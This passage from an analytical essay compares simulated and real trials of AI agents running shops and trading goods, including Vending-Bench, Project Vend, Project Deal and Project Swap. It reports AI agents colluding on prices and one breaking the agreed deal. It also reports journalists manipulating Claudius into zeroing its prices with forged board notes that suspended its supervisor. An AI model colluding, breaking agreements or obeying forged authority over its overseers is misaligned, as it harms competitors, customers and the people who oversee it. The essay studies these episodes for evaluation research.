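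In a more recent test, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

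The first real counterpart did much worse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). The agent, called Claudius, also ordered tungsten cubes and promised to appear in person wearing a blazer and a red tie.

In the project's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius customer-tracking software and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weekly losses largely disappeared as the phase went on. The real shops therefore came to resemble the simulation in one respect, since an agent could run a machine profitably in both. But Anthropic kept changing the setup and had no unchanged shop for comparison, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

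Claudius faced a harder test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with it through a chat channel (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). They twice persuaded it to drop all its prices to zero, once by appealing to its "communist roots" and once with forged board meeting notes suspending its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

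The Vending-Bench 2 simulation includes hostile suppliers, while in the newsroom the threat came from customers, who could invent new tricks whenever an old one failed. An agent selected for high scores in the simulation could learn to bargain hard with wholesalers and still give away its stock to a customer with a forged document. The newsroom may be as unusual as the simulation, though, since most people who use a vending machine don't spend weeks trying to bankrupt it. Results can therefore differ widely even between two real shops.

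Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The machines were at AI companies and similar firms, where customers probably knew more about language models than the general public. The second version of Vending-Bench then drew on lessons from real deployments. That should make it more realistic, but a problem found in both those machines and the new simulation doesn't count as a successful prediction, because the designers may have included it after seeing it in a real deployment. A fair test would need a machine installed after they had finished the simulation, preferably with the same model running both.

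### Markets with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and each had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

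Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and the participants didn't know which run would count. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are fairly large given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

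The participants hardly noticed a difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

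In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, an agent that loses money goes bankrupt whether or not anyone notices. In a real market, a customer who doesn't notice a bad deal has no reason to switch agents. Participants in Project Deal could compare all four results, but an ordinary customer would see only one. Unless someone published comparisons, a better negotiator could therefore make its users richer for years without gaining many customers. A simulation that eliminates agents by their earnings would overstate selection for negotiating skill in such a market.

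Some participants had asked for friendly agents and others for hard bargainers, but these instructions made little difference. Sellers who wanted aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices, and they didn't reduce what buyers paid. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled as a weary cowboy throughout.

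A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap*, followed in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the agents'. The agents agreed with their owners on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agents still got about two pairs in five wrong.

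According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would have the same problem if it knew as little, because it would consistently pursue the wrong books.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. If this holds for commercial agents, a firm that tests many prompts and keeps the best will find little difference in negotiating skill between them. Most of the selection for that skill will happen among models, which change far less often. The pattern doesn't hold for every task, and in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, prompts alone made a large difference to accuracy. The comparison also depends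 on which models and instructions the researchers test. Two similar models would make less difference than Opus and Haiku did, and an untested instruction might make more.

### What a re-run can check

Re-running a trading floor lets researchers test how the same people would have done with a different agent. In an ordinary market, someone with a stronger agent may also have better goods or more money. In a re-run, the books and preferences stay the same while the model changes, so any systematic difference in results must come from the model. Researchers can also repeat the run to separate a model's usual performance from luck. They can test an explanation for poor trades too, for example by giving the agents their owners' full rankings and measuring how much the trades improve.

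Researchers should first check whether the re-runs reproduce the original. Suppose they run a floor 39 more times with the same models and instructions, and compare the number of trades. If nothing relevant has changed, the original is equally likely to hold any place among the 40 results, so it has a 5% chance of being the highest or the lowest. If it is, the researchers should look for something that the re-runs left out. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a re-run with a different model would be right, because every run in the test used the same models.

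However, each re-run starts from the same interviews, so it leaves out how people would react to earlier results. In a continuing market, a disappointed user might write new instructions, refuse the next deal or switch to another agent, and sellers might bring different goods after learning what sold. These responses determine which agents spread. Repeating a trading floor a hundred times still covers only the same group of Anthropic employees, who may describe their tastes to a language model more clearly than other people would.

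Even the original run can be less of a field test than it appears. In Project Deal, the agents negotiated in the same way in all four runs, and the run that counted differed mainly in that people exchanged their goods afterwards. Agreement between the runs therefore shows that the results are repeatable. Evidence about the world outside the experiment comes from the interviews, the real belongings and the participants' opinions.

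Andon Labs has tried to combine simulation with real deployment using "digital clones". ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes these as copies of a real environment that continue as simulations. Agents may recognize a pure simulation as a test, and nobody can repeat a real deployment exactly, so a clone is meant to be both realistic and repeatable. For example, researchers could copy a shop's stock, messages and bank balance on a Monday morning and have five models each take over a copy. Each model's first few decisions should be a good guide to what it would do in the real shop. After a few simulated weeks, though, most of the customers' messages would come from the simulation, so the clone would have the same weaknesses as any other simulated shop.

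### Selection itself

None of the cases above follows a population of agents through repeated rounds of removal and copying. The pricing programs learned, the petrol stations bought software, and Anthropic kept revising Claudius instead of letting rival shopkeepers replace it. When simulation and field results match in these cases, they support claims about how agents respond to competition, but give much less support to claims about what kind of agent would survive a hundred rounds of selection.

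ZenML reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before GPT took over. This is a small example of real selection by performance, but a single replacement can't show which traits selection favours. The location or the rent might have caused the loss, and the owners might have chosen GPT for reasons unrelated to its preferences or planning.

Better evidence would need a record of which agents were in use, how they performed and how each one changed. Researchers could then split a change in the population's average into two parts:

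`change in average = Σ (s_i′ − s_i) × z_i + Σ s_i′ × (z_i′ − z_i)`

Here `s_i` is the share of users with agent `i`, `z_i` is the trait of interest, and a prime marks the later value. The first sum is the effect of users moving between agents, and the second is the effect of changes in the agents themselves, through learning or new versions.

Suppose two pricing programs each run half of all petrol stations. Program A earns 10 cents a litre and program B earns 6, so the average is 8. A year later, A runs 70% of the stations and still earns 10 cents, while an update has raised B's earnings to 8. The average is now 9.4 cents. Of the 1.4-cent rise, 0.8 comes from stations that moved to A and 0.6 from the update. Someone who saw only the average might attribute the whole rise to competition between the programs. In Project Vend, all of the improvement within each shop is the same kind of gain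 as the one from the update.

The first part doesn't prove selection for the trait either, since stations could have moved to A because it was cheaper to install. If the trait were coherence, `z` would have to be a score on a test of consistent choices given to every version of every agent, and companies would have to share those scores along with their user numbers.

Financial markets have a much longer history of competition between programs, but which programs profit has changed with the markets' rules. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) traces how the main constraint on market design moved from traders' rationality to speed, and later to control over the order of transactions. In continuous trading, a program can profit by reacting slightly sooner than its rivals. If an exchange instead collects orders and executes them together, that advantage shrinks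 or disappears. A record of which trading programs survived would therefore need to include the rules they traded under. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the effect of rules that favor faster programs for a general result of competition.

The number of independent decisions also matters. If one headquarters installs a program at 1,000 petrol stations, the program gains 1,000 users through a single choice, which might have been a mistake. Counting each station separately would make weak evidence of selection look overwhelming.
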